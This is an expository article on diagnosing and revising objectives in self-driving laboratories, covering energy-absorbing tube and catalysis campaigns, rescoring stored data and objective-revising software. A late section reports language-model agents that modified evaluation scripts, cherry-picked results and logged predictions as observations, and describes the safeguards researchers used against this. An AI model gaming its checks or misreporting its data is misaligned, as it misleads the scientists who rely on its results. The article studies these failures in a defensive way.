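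1. Is the recorded outcome correct? The team checks the raw signal and, if possible, measures the sample again with a different instrument. If the value was wrong, the instrument or the analysis script misread the sample.
2. Does the sample score well but lack the quality the team wanted when the campaign began? If so, the search has found a loophole.
3. Do samples with similar scores have different problems, so that a scientist would change different things about them? If so, the score omits information that the search could use.
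4. Would the team now choose a sample that its original goal ranks lower? If so, the scientists want something else.

The reaction from the first section could suffer from any of these faults.

| Fault | Invented example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The instrument misreads | Tar saturates the detector and the script reports a 97% yield | Fix the measurement and remeasure the affected samples |
| A loophole | The yield really is 90%, but nobody can separate the product from the catalyst | Change the rule so that it stops rewarding such samples |
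| The score omits information | Two runs yield 40%, one because the reaction was unfinished and the other because the product had decomposed | Give the algorithm more of the outcome |
| The scientists want something else | A by-product glows, and the team decides to pursue it | State the new goal and write an objective for it |

The measurement comes first because a false reading can look like the other faults. The tar attracts the search as a loophole does, but it is a misreading under the test because a correct measurement would remove the problem. Penalising brown samples instead would leave false yields in the data and might reject a good product that is brown.

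### The Boston energy-absorption campaign

The Boston campaign behind Snapp and Brown's advice changed its objective partway through. *Superlative mechanical energy absorbing efficiency discovered through self-driving lab-human partnership* (Snapp, Verdier and colleagues, 2024) describes the search for printed structures that absorb as much energy as possible when crushed. Each design was a hollow tube with eleven geometric settings, which could give it a lobed cross-section or a twist. The laboratory could print each tube in any of seven polymers, and typically made and tested about 50 tubes a day. Of 25,387 experiments, 13,250 gave valid data.

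Energy absorbed per gram might seem the obvious score, but it has a loophole that the team recognised beforehand. Pressing harder on a structure nearly always makes it absorb more energy, whereas padding has to keep the stress below the level that would damage whatever it protects. The team therefore scored efficiency at a threshold stress $\sigma_t$:

$$K_s = \frac{1}{\sigma_t}\int_0^{\varepsilon_t}\sigma(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$$

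Here $\sigma$ is the stress, $\varepsilon$ is the fraction by which the tube has been compressed, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the compression at which the stress first passes the threshold. The integral is the energy absorbed up to that point. An efficiency of 100% would mean the stress rose to the threshold at once and stayed there until the tube was completely flat.

Before experiment 4,829, the algorithm chose designs by their efficiency at one fixed threshold. The researchers then noticed that a tube could score badly for several reasons. As an illustration, three hypothetical tubes all yield at 5% compression and pack solid at 70%, after which the stress rises sharply. The fixed threshold is 4 megapascals (MPa).

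| Tube | Stress between yielding and packing solid | Efficiency at 4 MPa | Best efficiency at any threshold | Threshold where the best occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | Steady at 1 MPa | 17% | 68% | 1 MPa |
| Hard | Steady at 5 MPa | 2% | 68% | 5 MPa |
| Collapsing | Peaks at 4 MPa, then drops to 1 MPa | 19% | 19% | 4 MPa |

At the fixed threshold, the soft tube and the collapsing tube get nearly the same score. But the soft tube already has a good shape and may only need thicker walls or a stiffer polymer, while the collapsing tube needs a different shape. The hard tube scores worst because its stress passes 4 MPa at 4% compression and the score ignores everything after that. Slightly thinner walls might make it the best of the three.

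The team replaced the single score with two numbers for each tube: its best efficiency at any threshold and the threshold where that best occurs. The running best then rose rapidly from 45% to 55%.

The old score lost information, but Snapp and colleagues don't report that it favoured bad tubes. They found the problem by asking why tubes scored low, so a team that inspected only its top samples could easily have missed it.

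But the new score changed what counted as a good tube. The old score favoured tubes that protect an object with one particular breaking point, while the new one favours tubes that work well at their own best stress. A designer who needs protection at 4 MPa gains nothing from a tube that is 68% efficient at 1 MPa. The broader goal is still reasonable, because the campaign later found that, across the seven polymers, the threshold at which the best designs worked was strongly correlated with the strength of the solid polymer. A designer can therefore choose the material to suit the threshold and then look for a good shape.

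The revised score could also have rewarded flimsy tubes, which might crush very evenly at a stress too low to protect anything. Recording the threshold next to the efficiency makes such tubes easy to spot. The results don't suggest that the search favoured them, because in every polymer the efficiency peaked at a distinct threshold instead of rising towards the lowest stresses.

It is hard to say how much of the ten-point gain came from the revision. The running best is plotted as the highest efficiency at any threshold, which the team could calculate for earlier tubes because the testing machine records the whole stress curve. The algorithm did not optimise this measure before experiment 4,829, so the measure would probably have improved once it did. No parallel campaign kept the old score, and Snapp and colleagues explain that they were looking for new structures, not measuring how much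 their methods accelerated the search. They also attribute some of the campaign's large jumps to luck.

### Two interventions that left the objective alone

The researchers highlight two later interventions, which were also followed by large gains.

| Experiment | What the researchers noticed | What they changed | Running best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,829 | Tubes scored low for different reasons | The objective | 45% to 55% |
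| 15,678 | Many tubes passed the weight check but failed the height check | How the robot removed tubes from the printer | 60% to 68% |
| 17,730 | The surrogate model underpredicted the best tubes | Which data the model used | 70.6% to 75.2% |

At experiment 15,678, the problem affected polymers that do not spring back when deformed. The laboratory had been heating the print bed after each print to make the tube easy to remove, but a warm tube could deform as the robot pulled it away. The two quality checks together helped locate the fault, since a misshapen tube of the right weight contained the right amount of material and had probably lost its shape after printing. The team changed the procedure to let these tubes cool before removal.

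Revising the objective here would have made matters worse. If the team had stopped checking the height so that more results counted as valid, the search would have favoured tubes that survived rough handling. The structure with the campaign's highest single score was later made of polylactic acid, a common printing plastic that the hot removal could deform.

The problem at experiment 17,730 was the surrogate model. A Gaussian process fitted to a wide range of designs tends to smooth out a narrow peak, because it uses the same length scales for the peak and for the large regions of poor designs around it. Snapp and Brown illustrate this with the campaign's data. A model fitted to all 13,250 valid results predicted about 70% for the best tubes, even those that had measured higher. A model fitted only to the 4,060 results near the maximum predicted high scores better, but one fitted to 410 results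 did worse because it had too little data.

After the team switched to a model of the region around the best result, the highest measured efficiency reached 75.2%, although repeats of that design averaged slightly less. The highest efficiency previously known was 71.8%, for balsa wood.

A stalled score therefore doesn't mean that the objective is wrong, and a jump after an intervention doesn't mean that the intervention corrected it. The team also narrowed the search without changing the score. It noticed that every design with at least 65% efficiency filled 5 to 21% of its volume with material. Since software can calculate this figure before printing, the team had the algorithm concentrate on low-density designs.

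### A detector that saturated

In *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment*, Yeow, Xiao and colleagues report a misreading that affected the best samples. At the University of Liverpool, a language model chose catalyst mixtures in batches of 16 to maximise hydrogen production. A mobile robot carried the samples between stations that mixed them, illuminated them and measured the hydrogen produced.

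In the first 20 batches, each sample spent 60 minutes under the lamp. The best mixtures then produced more hydrogen than the gas chromatograph could measure properly. The instrument calculates the amount of each gas from the area of its peak, but above a certain level the hydrogen peak visibly split in two. The team set the limit of reliable readings just below that level, at the equivalent of about 60 micromoles per hour.

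This fault probably made the best samples look worse than they were, whereas the tar made a failed reaction look like a record result. The fault would have hidden differences between the mixtures that were most important to compare. The language model could not have detected it, because it received only the peak areas. A person looking at the traces could see the split, which is already visible in the trace for sample 142. If the samples are numbered in order, more than half of the first 320 experiments were still to come at that point.

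The team cut the illumination to 15 minutes so that the readings would stay within range. It then had the model use the next three batches mainly to remeasure good mixtures, which would show how the old readings related to the new ones. If a mixture produces hydrogen at a steady rate, it should produce about a quarter as much in 15 minutes as in an hour.

The objective was still the amount of hydrogen produced, but the team corrected how they measured it. In a later instruction to the language model, they nevertheless called this an "updated goal". That is partly right, because a mixture that starts slowly may do well over an hour but poorly over 15 minutes, while one that reacts fast and then fades may do the opposite. Yeow and colleagues expected the ranking of mixtures to stay similar and said so in their instructions.

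The best recipe changed from 0.5 millilitres of the platinum solution at 60 minutes to 1.25 millilitres at 15 minutes. Different reaction speeds could explain this, but so could the saturated detector, which might have hidden the benefit of extra platinum. It may also be that the better recipe had not been tested earlier in the search.

The change also caused an error later in one run. In batch 29, the language model went back to the best recipe from the 60-minute experiments, which affected the remaining batches. The team blames the limited amount of text the model could process at once and a failure of its data-analysis tool. A laboratory can reduce this risk by labelling every reading with its illumination time and keeping old readings out of any list of current best results.

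The Liverpool campaign also shows how a correct score can leave out useful information. Adding a detergent, sodium dodecyl sulfate, increased hydrogen production and visibly changed the mixture. Most of the catalyst particles had been well under a micrometre across, but their median diameter was 7.8 micrometres after the addition. The language model's input included the hydrogen results but not the change in the mixture. The team could have included it, but didn't because it was comparing the model with human chemists. The change suggested experiments that the hydrogen score alone would not have, and the researchers ran them separately on the best recipe from the first 20 batches. Two similar detergents gave 108 and 99 micromoles of hydrogen per hour, compared with 93 for the original.

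### When the scientists change the target

Some laboratories expect the objective to change and design their software to allow it. *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (2026) describes a system called BOARS, in which an operator refines the objective during the experiment by voting for or against each spectrum as it arrives. The system found the optimum the operator wanted much faster than manual optimization. Because a new preference enters as an ordinary vote, the team may have no clear record of when the objective changed.

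*Autonomous Materials Exploration by Integrating Automated Phase Identification and AI-Assisted Human Reasoning* (Chang, Amsler and colleagues, 2026) describes SARA-H, a system in which the changes are explicit. SARA-H looks for ways to make particular crystal structures, or phases, in thin oxide films. A laser briefly heats a narrow stripe of film, which then cools so fast that it can preserve phases that would normally change into others. An X-ray beam scans the stripe, and software estimates how much of each phase it contains. The settings are the composition of the film, the peak temperature and the heating time.

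The scientists begin with a list of candidate phases. In each round the algorithm tries to maximise the amount of one phase, then moves on to another on the list. The scientists can add or remove phases at any time, which changes the objective for the following rounds.

In a campaign on films of bismuth, titanium and oxygen, they narrowed the list twice.

| Stage | Rounds | Phases on the list | Why the list changed |
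|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 45 | 12 | |
| Refined exploration | 25 | Fewer than 12 | Some phases seemed impossible to make with this method |
| Targeting | 50 | 3 | The team wanted to concentrate on its initial aim |

As the list shrank from twelve phases in the first stage to three in the last, the number of rounds each phase got rose from only three or four to 16 or 17.

The team's aim stayed the same, though this may look like a case of scientists deciding they wanted something else. The team set out to test a prediction that adding bismuth would stabilise anatase, a useful form of titanium dioxide that tends to turn into a less useful one, and to study how the oxides form. The first stage surveyed all the phases, and the last returned to the original question. The campaign found evidence that bismuth hinders anatase's change into the less useful form.

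Changing the list of phases was still an objective revision, because the scientists did it after looking at results. Chang and colleagues mention three reasons for dropping a phase: the algorithm may have mapped it well enough, it may be impossible to make, or the scientists may have become more interested in other phases. Only the last reason involves a change in what the scientists want. Scientists should report which reason applied to each phase, because readers can check from the data whether a phase was well mapped but not whether the team had lost interest in it.

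Earlier measurements stayed useful after the scientists narrowed the list, because every X-ray scan gives information about all the candidate phases. The main risk is dropping a phase too soon. Later scans still give the model information about a dropped phase, but the algorithm stops searching for conditions that would produce it.

The evidence that human guidance made the search faster is indirect. In simulations based on the bismuth–titanium data, searches that used phase information found the best conditions for a phase with two to five times fewer experiments than random selection. Searches that targeted one phase from the start did better than those that worked through the whole list. Chang and colleagues expect a search to fall between the two when a person shortens the list. That assumes the person removes the right phases. The real campaign also had no comparison run in which nobody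 changed the list.

In the same work, the crystals in bismuth oxide films lined up when the films melted and solidified again, so many of the expected X-ray peaks were missing and the software's phase labels became unreliable. The team corrected the labels in the affected region after the campaign. An expert could have corrected them during the campaign, which would also have kept the algorithm from choosing experiments based on doubtful labels.

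### Prompting people when progress falls

People have to notice a problem before they can work through the four questions. The Argonne and Chicago "AI advisor" from the first section helps by alerting them when performance declines, but it leaves the decision to them. According to the University of Chicago, stock-trading software inspired the idea. For now, information flows mainly from the advisor to the researchers, but the developers hope later versions will learn from the researchers' decisions.

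An alert of this kind works better for some faults than others. Lost information or a saturated detector can slow the search, because the best scores stop rising. A loophole raises the score instead. When the search finds the tar, the best recorded yield jumps from 62% to 97%, so an alarm triggered by a decline does not go off.

Performance can also decline when nothing is wrong, as it did with the exploratory run at 100 °C in the first version of the reaction example.

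A laboratory could add an alert for results that are much better than expected. The surrogate model predicted a yield of 50% at 100 °C with a standard deviation of 12 points, so a reading of 97% is almost four standard deviations above the prediction. A genuine discovery would also set off the alert, but the team would want to look at that anyway.

### Why laboratories may not report loopholes

None of the changes described above closed a loophole that a search had already found. Tiihonen and colleagues' study of perovskite films comes close, because badly made films gave good stability readings, but those readings would count as misreadings under the test.

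Physical campaigns may have fewer loopholes. An algorithm that can change only four growth settings has much less room to find one than a software agent that can take almost any action. It also can't rewrite an instrument's measurements. But the tar example needs only one setting, temperature, so a small search space offers limited protection.

Loopholes may also go unreported for several reasons. A team that finds one in the first few days may regard the repair as part of setting up the equipment. A team writing about a new material has little reason to describe a score it abandoned. And if nobody notices the loophole, the team will report the result as a success.

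Quality control can also hide loopholes in the objective. Nearly half of the Boston experiments did not produce valid data, probably mostly for reasons unrelated to the objective. In such a campaign, a few samples that scored well for the wrong reason and then failed a check could go unnoticed among thousands of ordinary failures. The check would exclude the bad samples, but the team would not learn that its score was steering the search towards them.

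Laboratories could make such cases easier to study by keeping a short log of every change to the objective. For each change, the log would record the sample that prompted it, that sample's score under the old and new rules, and which of the four faults the team thought it had found. A photograph or raw trace of the sample would let other researchers judge for themselves.

### Warning signs

Snapp and Brown advise operators to keep reviewing six settings: the range of designs, the performance metric, the surrogate model, the acquisition function, the method for maximising that function, and the data used to fit the model. They recommend four kinds of plot for deciding which of these to change.

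| Plot | What it shows | What may need changing |
|---|---|---|
| Response scatter plots | Score against each design setting in turn | The range of designs |
| Parity plot | Predicted score against measured score | The surrogate model, its data or the acquisition function |
| Proximity plot | Score of each earlier design against its distance from the newest one | The acquisition function, the surrogate model or its data |
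| Performance gamut | Score against a second property | The performance metric, or how many candidate designs the software considers |

Only the performance gamut is mainly a check on the objective, but the other three can also give clues.

**The best scores lie at the edge of the range.** Snapp and Brown read this as a sign that the range is too narrow and should be extended if possible. In their example it couldn't be, because the setting was a material property and no available material had a higher value. The same pattern can point to a loophole in the objective. If a score for the smoothness of printed parts keeps improving as the printer slows down, the best designs will collect at the lowest allowed speed, and a wider range would only produce slower prints. Before extending a range, the team should ask whether it would want the designs beyond it.

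**Similar designs get very different scores.** On a proximity plot, the designs closest to the newest one have a wide vertical spread. Snapp and Brown take this as a reason to re-examine the surrogate model. If a better model doesn't help, the instrument may be unreliable, or the score may be cutting off part of the outcome, as a fixed threshold can. For example, if the invented hard tube had yielded at 3.9 MPa instead of 5 and kept the same shape, its efficiency at 4 MPa would have been about 66% instead of 2%.

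**A second property falls sharply as the score rises.** Snapp and Brown suggest plotting a property that is related to the score but not directly tied to it, such as stiffness when the score is toughness. Stiffness distinguishes flexible materials from stiff, brittle ones with the same toughness. If the toughest samples are becoming too flexible to use, the objective needs a minimum stiffness. The team should choose the second property before it sees the results, because if it checks enough properties, one will probably look bad by chance.

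**A high-scoring sample looks wrong.** The four plots don't show this sign, so someone has to look at samples or photographs. A team could inspect the ten best samples each week, along with ten random ones from the rest. The random samples can reveal problems among the low scores, where the Boston team's problem lay, and help show whether a fault is specific to the best samples. It also makes sense to check the raw signals, since the split hydrogen peaks were visible only in the traces.

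Software shouldn't discard strange results automatically. Snapp and Brown warn that the best design in a large search space may look like an outlier. They recommend using all available measurements to decide whether an experiment ran correctly. They also find it easier to justify excluding data from the model based on a design's position in the search space than based on its score.

**A high score fails on repeat.** The Liverpool team made the best recipe from each of three searches 15 more times, because the original searches had not repeated them equally often. The human chemists' recipe averaged 126 micromoles per hour with a standard deviation of 8, while the language model's two recipes averaged 117 and 103 with standard deviations of 17 and 15. With that much variation, a single high reading is weak evidence of which recipe is best.

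If a design scores lower when the experiment is repeated, measuring the original sample again helps find the cause. If the second reading differs from the first, the instrument or the sample has changed. If the two readings agree but a fresh sample scores much lower, the laboratory probably isn't making the design consistently. Crushing destroys a tube, so a laboratory like Boston's can only test fresh copies and has to check its instruments separately, for example with standard parts.

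A reproducible score can still be wrong. The charred reaction would score 97% every time, and a second run at 100 °C would only reduce the surrogate model's uncertainty about that score, so someone has to look in the flask to find the problem.

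## Changing the objective without losing the data

After changing the objective formula, a team also has to update the stored results and the surrogate model to match, which takes longer than rewriting the formula. Otherwise, the model trains on a mixture of scores from the old and new formulas. Wakabayashi and Otsuka list adaptive problem formulation among the open problems for self-driving laboratories, so teams have no established procedure to copy. Taking the steps in the following order avoids the obvious mistakes.

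1. The team stops the algorithm from selecting new experiments. Runs already under way can finish, because their outcomes will still be valid.
2. It writes down the fault and the evidence for it, such as the sample that looked wrong and its raw signal.
3. It drafts the new objective and notes which stored samples should move up or down if the new rule works.
4. It rescores every stored outcome, including those of samples that did badly.
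5. It refits the surrogate model to the new scores. This includes the length scales and the noise level, which described the old score.
6. It compares the old and new rankings and inspects the samples that moved most.
7. It restarts the campaign and records the number of the first experiment that the new objective selected.

Writing down the fault first gives the team something to test the draft against. In the tar example, the team would note that the run at 100 °C scored 97 although the flask held almost no product. A rule that rejects saturated readings should remove that run and leave the runs at 40, 60 and 80 °C where they were. If one of those moves too, the rule does something the team did not intend, and the team goes back to step 3. The laboratory has not yet run any experiments under the faulty draft, so none are wasted. The team should still keep rejected drafts, because the number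 of rules it tried affects how far others can trust the result.

Kendall's τ in step 6 measures how well two rankings agree. It is the share of pairs that the old and new rules put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Forty samples form 780 pairs, so if the new rule reverses 78 of them, τ is 0.8.

Two scoring rules can agree closely overall and still disagree about the one sample that matters. Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026), in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, had language models write algorithms for a hard class of logic problems, along with objectives for ranking those algorithms. They scored all 414 stored algorithms under each of 42 objectives and combined the results into one ranking. The first objective, which a person had written, agreed closely with the combined ranking (a rank correlation of 0.96), but its second-ranked algorithm was 172nd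 in the combined ranking. The laboratory equivalent would be a sample that ranks second by exploiting a loophole in the objective, so a team should also compare the top ten samples under each rule.

### Why the raw outcomes matter

The Boston campaign's efficiency score, written $K$ here, illustrates what rescoring requires. $K$ is the energy absorbed per unit volume up to a threshold stress $\sigma_t$, divided by $\sigma_t$.

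Suppose sample A holds a stress of 1 MPa up to a strain of 0.6, meaning that it has lost 60% of its height, and sample B holds 2 MPa up to a strain of 0.4. In a real tube, stress rises gradually as the tube packs solid, but this example treats it as jumping past every threshold at these strains, so the energy is stress times strain. The old objective fixes $\sigma_t$ at 2 MPa, and the new one uses whichever threshold suits each sample best.

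| Sample | Energy absorbed (MJ/m³) | $K$ at 2 MPa | Best threshold | $K$ at best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 | 0.30 | 1 MPa | 0.60 |
| B | 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 | 0.40 | 2 MPa | 0.40 |

The ranking reverses, and the laboratory has not made a single new sample.

The laboratory could not have done this if it had stored only the old scores, because many curves give a $K$ of 0.30 at 2 MPa. One is the curve of a sample that holds 2 MPa up to a strain of 0.3, whose best $K$ is also 0.30. A sample that holds 0.6 MPa until it is completely flat gives another, but its best $K$ is 1.00. The old score therefore puts A's new score between 0.30 and 1.00, which is almost no help.

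Some revisions need only the stored score. If a team has stored distances from a target wavelength and wants to use squared distances instead, it can square the stored values. But if it moves the target from 500 to 510 nanometres, a stored distance of 10 could mean a wavelength of 490 or 510, so the new distance could be either 20 or zero.

Even a full record may lack a measurement that the new objective needs. If the new rule penalises cloudy samples and the laboratory has no photographs, someone has to re-examine the samples, assuming they still exist and have not aged. A laboratory should therefore store data that its current objective does not use, including images, complete spectra and failed runs, together with the calibration and the version of the analysis script.

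Changing the rule without rescoring is worse than either. If A were made again, the new copy would enter the data with a score of 0.60, while the original would still have 0.30. The surrogate model would treat the difference as experimental noise and give all its data less weight.

Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues (2026) designed lenz, the optimization software described in *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch*, to prevent this. The software logs every measured quantity separately and rebuilds its surrogate models from the log at each query. The team can use any quantity as an objective or a limit and change its role at any time. In a demonstration, a language-model agent used lenz to minimize the error of a simulated neural network under a limit on computing. Partway through, an instructor asked for the whole trade-off between error and computing instead.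 The agent made computing a second objective, revised the other limits and kept using all the earlier results. The demonstration covered only one synthetic problem, so it shows that the switch can work but doesn't measure how many experiments it would save in a real laboratory.

For some objectives, rescoring is routine. Carbone and colleagues score each X-ray measurement using all the others, so every new measurement changes the earlier scores.

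### What rescoring cannot repair

Rescoring changes the value of each stored sample but not its position in the design space. Those positions were selected using the old objective, so regions that are good under the new one may contain no samples. For example, if the old objective used a fixed threshold of 2 MPa, a tube that crushes at 0.5 MPa couldn't score above 0.25, however evenly it crushed. The search would have tried a few such tubes and then sampled elsewhere, so it could have missed a similar tube that is the best under the new objective.

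*Towards Autonomous Experimentation* (Khatamsaz, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes a real campaign with this difficulty. The goal was a tungsten-based alloy for use above 2,000 °C, and the researchers reformulated the problem at each of five batches. In the second batch they raised the required melting temperature and added tests for ductility. In the third they lowered the required yield strength from 50 to 40 MPa to favour ductility, and in the fifth they allowed rhenium as an ingredient. The first two batches had filtered out candidates below 50 MPa, so they presumably contained few alloys between 40 and 50 MPa. The first four batches provided no direct evidence about alloys containing rhenium.

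The old objective may also have determined how thoroughly the laboratory tested each sample. In Zhang and colleagues' search, an algorithm had to rank roughly in the top half to be tested on problems with more than 640 variables, and near the top tenth to be tested on problems with more than 1,280. Later objectives put more weight on large problems, but the algorithms that had failed the early screening had no results on those problems to rescore. A laboratory creates the same gap when it runs a slow ageing test only on samples that pass a quick one.

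To find the gaps, a team can list the untried designs whose predicted score plus twice its uncertainty exceeds the best score so far under the new objective. If these designs cover much of the allowed range, the old data are not enough to locate the optimum. The check can still miss gaps because the model's length scales are based mostly on densely sampled regions. If the new score varies faster elsewhere, the model's uncertainty there is too small.

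### Restart, continue or explore

Restarting from scratch makes sense when the old readings are false and the raw signals are gone, but otherwise it discards valid outcomes. *Warm Starting Bayesian Optimization* (2016), which deals with series of related problems, notes that the common practice of testing the earlier problem's best solutions on the new one helps, but does not use what the earlier search learned from its non-optimal points. Those points matter even more after a revision, since one of them may be the new best.

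A laboratory that has kept only old scores can still use them. Wakabayashi and Otsuka include multi-task models among the ways to reuse data from related experiments. Such a model estimates how closely the old and new scores follow each other. The laboratory would need some samples with both scores to estimate this well.

The option that takes the least extra work is to continue with all the rescored data and rely on the acquisition function to select experiments that fill the gaps. Whether it does depends on the acquisition rule. Suppose the best tube has a new score of 0.60, and the model makes these predictions for two candidates.

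| Candidate | Predicted $K$ | Standard deviation | Upper bound, $\lambda = 1$ | Upper bound, $\lambda = 2$ | Expected improvement on 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the best tube | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.0040 |
| In the empty region | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.0029 |

Setting $\lambda = 2$ places the next experiment in the empty region. With $\lambda = 1$ or expected improvement, the next experiment stays next to the best tube, and the search may keep refining a design it happened to find under the old objective.

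Adding exploratory points removes this dependence. The team spreads a batch of experiments evenly over the regions that could still contain the optimum, then returns to the normal acquisition function. Most of these experiments will score poorly, but they give the model a more representative sample for estimating its length scales. A team with 80 experiments left could reasonably use 10 of them this way. With only 10 left, it would do better to raise $\lambda$ for a few rounds.

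Rescoring old outcomes assumes that the same design still gives the same outcome. *Integrating Multi-Source Feedback in Computational Design* (2026) simulates a harder case, in which the optimum moves after every ten trials, with 50 trials in total. If an optimum moves because a reagent has aged or a machine has drifted, the old outcomes are out of date and rescoring cannot correct them.

### Modelling outcomes instead of the score

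A team that expects to revise its objective can build the surrogate model so that a revision hardly affects it. *Bayesian Optimization of Composite Functions* (2019) writes the objective as

$$f(x) = g(h(x))$$

where $h(x)$ is the set of outcomes that a costly experiment returns and $g$ is a scoring rule that a computer can evaluate cheaply. The surrogate model predicts $h$. To assess an untried design, the software draws many possible outcomes from the model, applies $g$ to each and averages the improvements over the best score so far. Expected improvement no longer has a simple formula, so this sampling takes more computation.

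When the team revises the objective, it replaces $g$ and keeps the model. Suppose the model predicts that a recipe will emit at 500 nanometres with a standard deviation of 5, and the score is the negative squared distance from the target. For a target of 500, the expected score is −25, which comes entirely from the uncertainty. If the team moves the target to 510, the expected score becomes −(10² + 5²) = −125. The software can recalculate the expected score for every candidate without another experiment or step 5 of the procedure. This also works when $g$ is a utility learned from a judge.

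Modelling outcomes rather than the score can also speed up the search before any revision. Suppose two recipes emit at 480 and 520 nanometres and the target is 500. Both miss by 20, so a model of the score gives no reason to expect a better result between them. A model of the wavelength, however, predicts about 500 halfway between the two recipes. *Thinking inside the box* (2022), a tutorial on such methods, gives matching a set of observed values as a common case.

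Outcomes also often vary more smoothly than scores. A tube's stress is easy to model with a Gaussian process, but the sudden drop in $K$ once that stress passes a fixed threshold would be hard to model.

The method becomes awkward when the outcome is a whole curve. *BoTorch* (2019), which describes a widely used software library, includes an example that models the concentrations of a chemical at 12 positions in a channel. A stress curve may have a thousand points, so a team would probably model a few features of it, such as the stress on the plateau and the strain at which the plateau ends. The team has to choose these features in advance. If a later objective depends on a different feature, such as a brief peak at the start of the curve, the team has to go back to the raw data and fit a new model. A model of outcomes also provides no more information than a model of scores about regions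 where no experiments have been run.

### Old comparisons after a change of preference

When a judge preferred one vase to another, the answer reflected the judge's taste at that moment, and no formula can rescore that comparison for a different taste.

The old comparisons often need no conversion. If the team adds a measured limit, such as a maximum printing time, and the judge's preferences haven't changed, the comparisons remain valid, and the software applies the limit on top of the learned utility. They also remain valid if the team extends the range of designs.

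The team should ask the judge to compare designs again if the judge lacked information that now matters. For example, judges who saw only the front of a part need to compare the designs again if the new objective also covers the back. The judge can start with pairs near the top of the current ranking, because those answers could change the recommendation.

Down-weighting old comparisons suits preferences that drift without a clear break. The software multiplies each comparison's contribution to the log-likelihood by a weight between 0 and 1, so two old answers weighted at 0.5 count as much as one new answer. Zhang and colleagues use a rule of this type for ageing objectives, multiplying the weight by 0.9 each round, which leaves 35% after ten rounds and 12% after twenty. With a human judge, repeating early questions without saying so can show whether such a rate is sensible. If the judge's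 new answers match the early ones as often as they match recent ones, down-weighting only discards information.

Khatamsaz and colleagues propose a scheme in which designers vote between pairs of alloys and the software counts the wins. They argue that designers can then update their preferences without losing what the search learned under the old ones. This is true of the alloys' measured properties, but votes cast under the old preferences can skew the count. If an alloy won eight of ten votes before the designers changed their minds and one of five afterward, its overall win rate would be 60%, although they now choose it 20% of the time. The study did not test this situation, because it used a fixed formula in place of designers throughout.

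### When software revises the objective

Some recent systems draft or select new objectives. The danger is that the fastest way to raise a score is to make the goal easier. For example, if a team wants a yield of 80% and the software is allowed to edit the target, it can lower the target to 60%, which the run at 60 °C has already met.

Khatamsaz and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Du, Yu and colleagues (*Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents*, 2025) all guard against this by including something the software cannot change.

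| Work | What the software changed | Who approved the changes | What it could not change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khatamsaz and colleagues | The relative weights of four alloy properties | Nobody during the run | A utility function based on expert opinion |
| Zhang and colleagues | The scoring rules and how much each one counted | Nobody; a language model reviewed them | The research goal and the schedule of tests |
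| Du and colleagues | Which properties to score, with their limits and weights | Scientists in one mode; in a second they only commented on results, and in a third they had no part | The stated goal and a set of final measures hidden during the run |

In the alloy study, the software picked a set of weights, found the alloy that best satisfied them and scored that alloy with the utility function. Bayesian optimization then used the score to pick the next weights. Weights that were easy to satisfy therefore scored well only if they led to a good alloy. Over 30 simulated runs of 40 rounds each, most of the improvement came in the first few rounds.

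The safeguard depends on the quality of the utility function. The best alloy had a yield strength of 206.6 MPa and a density of 7.8 g/cm³. The function gives 99% of the credit for strength at 200 MPa and no extra credit for densities below 8 g/cm³, so the search stopped just past both thresholds. That is the right result if the experts chose the thresholds well. Nobody made the alloy, and its properties are model predictions.

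Zhang and colleagues kept the tests fixed because, in preliminary experiments with fewer restrictions, their agents drifted away from the goal, modified the evaluation scripts and cherry-picked favourable results. The final system weights each scoring rule's vote by how well it agrees with the others, which reduces the influence of outlying rules but does not help when most of the rules share a bias. A group of 23 similar objectives held 74% of the total weight, and the language model's review raised that to 90%.

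It is also unclear whether revising the objective improved the search. Zhang and colleagues compared runs by the largest problem size at which the best algorithm solved more than half of the test cases. A run with evolving objectives reached 1,280 variables. Two runs that kept the original human-written objective reached 2,560 and 640, and the first produced the fastest algorithm overall. Those two runs had the same settings but differed fourfold, so one run with evolving objectives isn't enough to show whether revision helped.

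Du and colleagues' system, SAGA, handles a wider range of problems. One module proposes objectives, another writes the code that computes them, a third searches for candidates and a fourth analyses the results. In the antibiotic task, the fully automatic version detected that molecules with high predicted activity tended to be less drug-like, so it added scores for drug-likeness and for stability in the body. Experts later confirmed that the stability score was correct. A version with fixed objectives kept exploiting the activity score. Revision can also make a goal harder, as when SAGA added an index that directly penalises rare-earth elements in a magnet design task.

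The team then made and tested 28 of the molecules. Four blocked more than 80% of bacterial growth when combined with a substance that weakens the bacteria's outer membrane, and one of the four also had minimal toxicity to human cells at its effective dose. All 28 molecules came from SAGA, so the tests do not show how much the changing objectives contributed.

SAGA cannot tune its objectives to the final evaluation measures because they are hidden from it, but those measures can reveal a shift to an easier goal only after the run ends. Such a shift could still happen in two ways. The module that writes the code can report that an objective is not feasible to compute, and the planning module then revises the plan. The module that analyses the results can also end the run early by marking the goal as met. Both abilities are useful, but in the automatic mode no person reviews either decision.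 SAGA also needs objectives that a computer can verify, so it is most likely to omit qualities that can be assessed only by experiment or by a person.

A laboratory that uses such software can let it propose revisions but not apply them, and should not let it edit recorded outcomes. Brunzema and colleagues found that their agent occasionally recorded predictions as if they were observations, and they stopped this with an explicit instruction. In a laboratory, allowing only the instruments to write to the log would be safer.

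The person who approves a revision also needs a test that the software has not seen. The team could pick ten stored samples, including some known failures, and rank them by inspection before the campaign's first revision. Any proposed objective then has to rank them in roughly the same order. An objective that is too lenient would tend to score the failures as highly as the good samples, and the team would notice this before running another experiment.

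## What a changed objective does to the campaign's statistics

A team can rescore its data correctly and still publish a claim that the campaign doesn't support. How much a revision matters depends on the claim.

| Claim | How a revision affects it | What the team needs |
|---|---|---|
| This sample has this property | Hardly at all | Fresh copies, measured after the team has chosen the sample |
| The method was faster | It changes which experiments count and how hard the target is | A baseline with the same objective and the same data |
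| The change caused the gain | The team has only a before-and-after comparison | A parallel campaign that keeps the old objective |
| This is the best of its kind | The team may have picked the measure because its sample does well on it | An established measure, and rivals measured in the same way |

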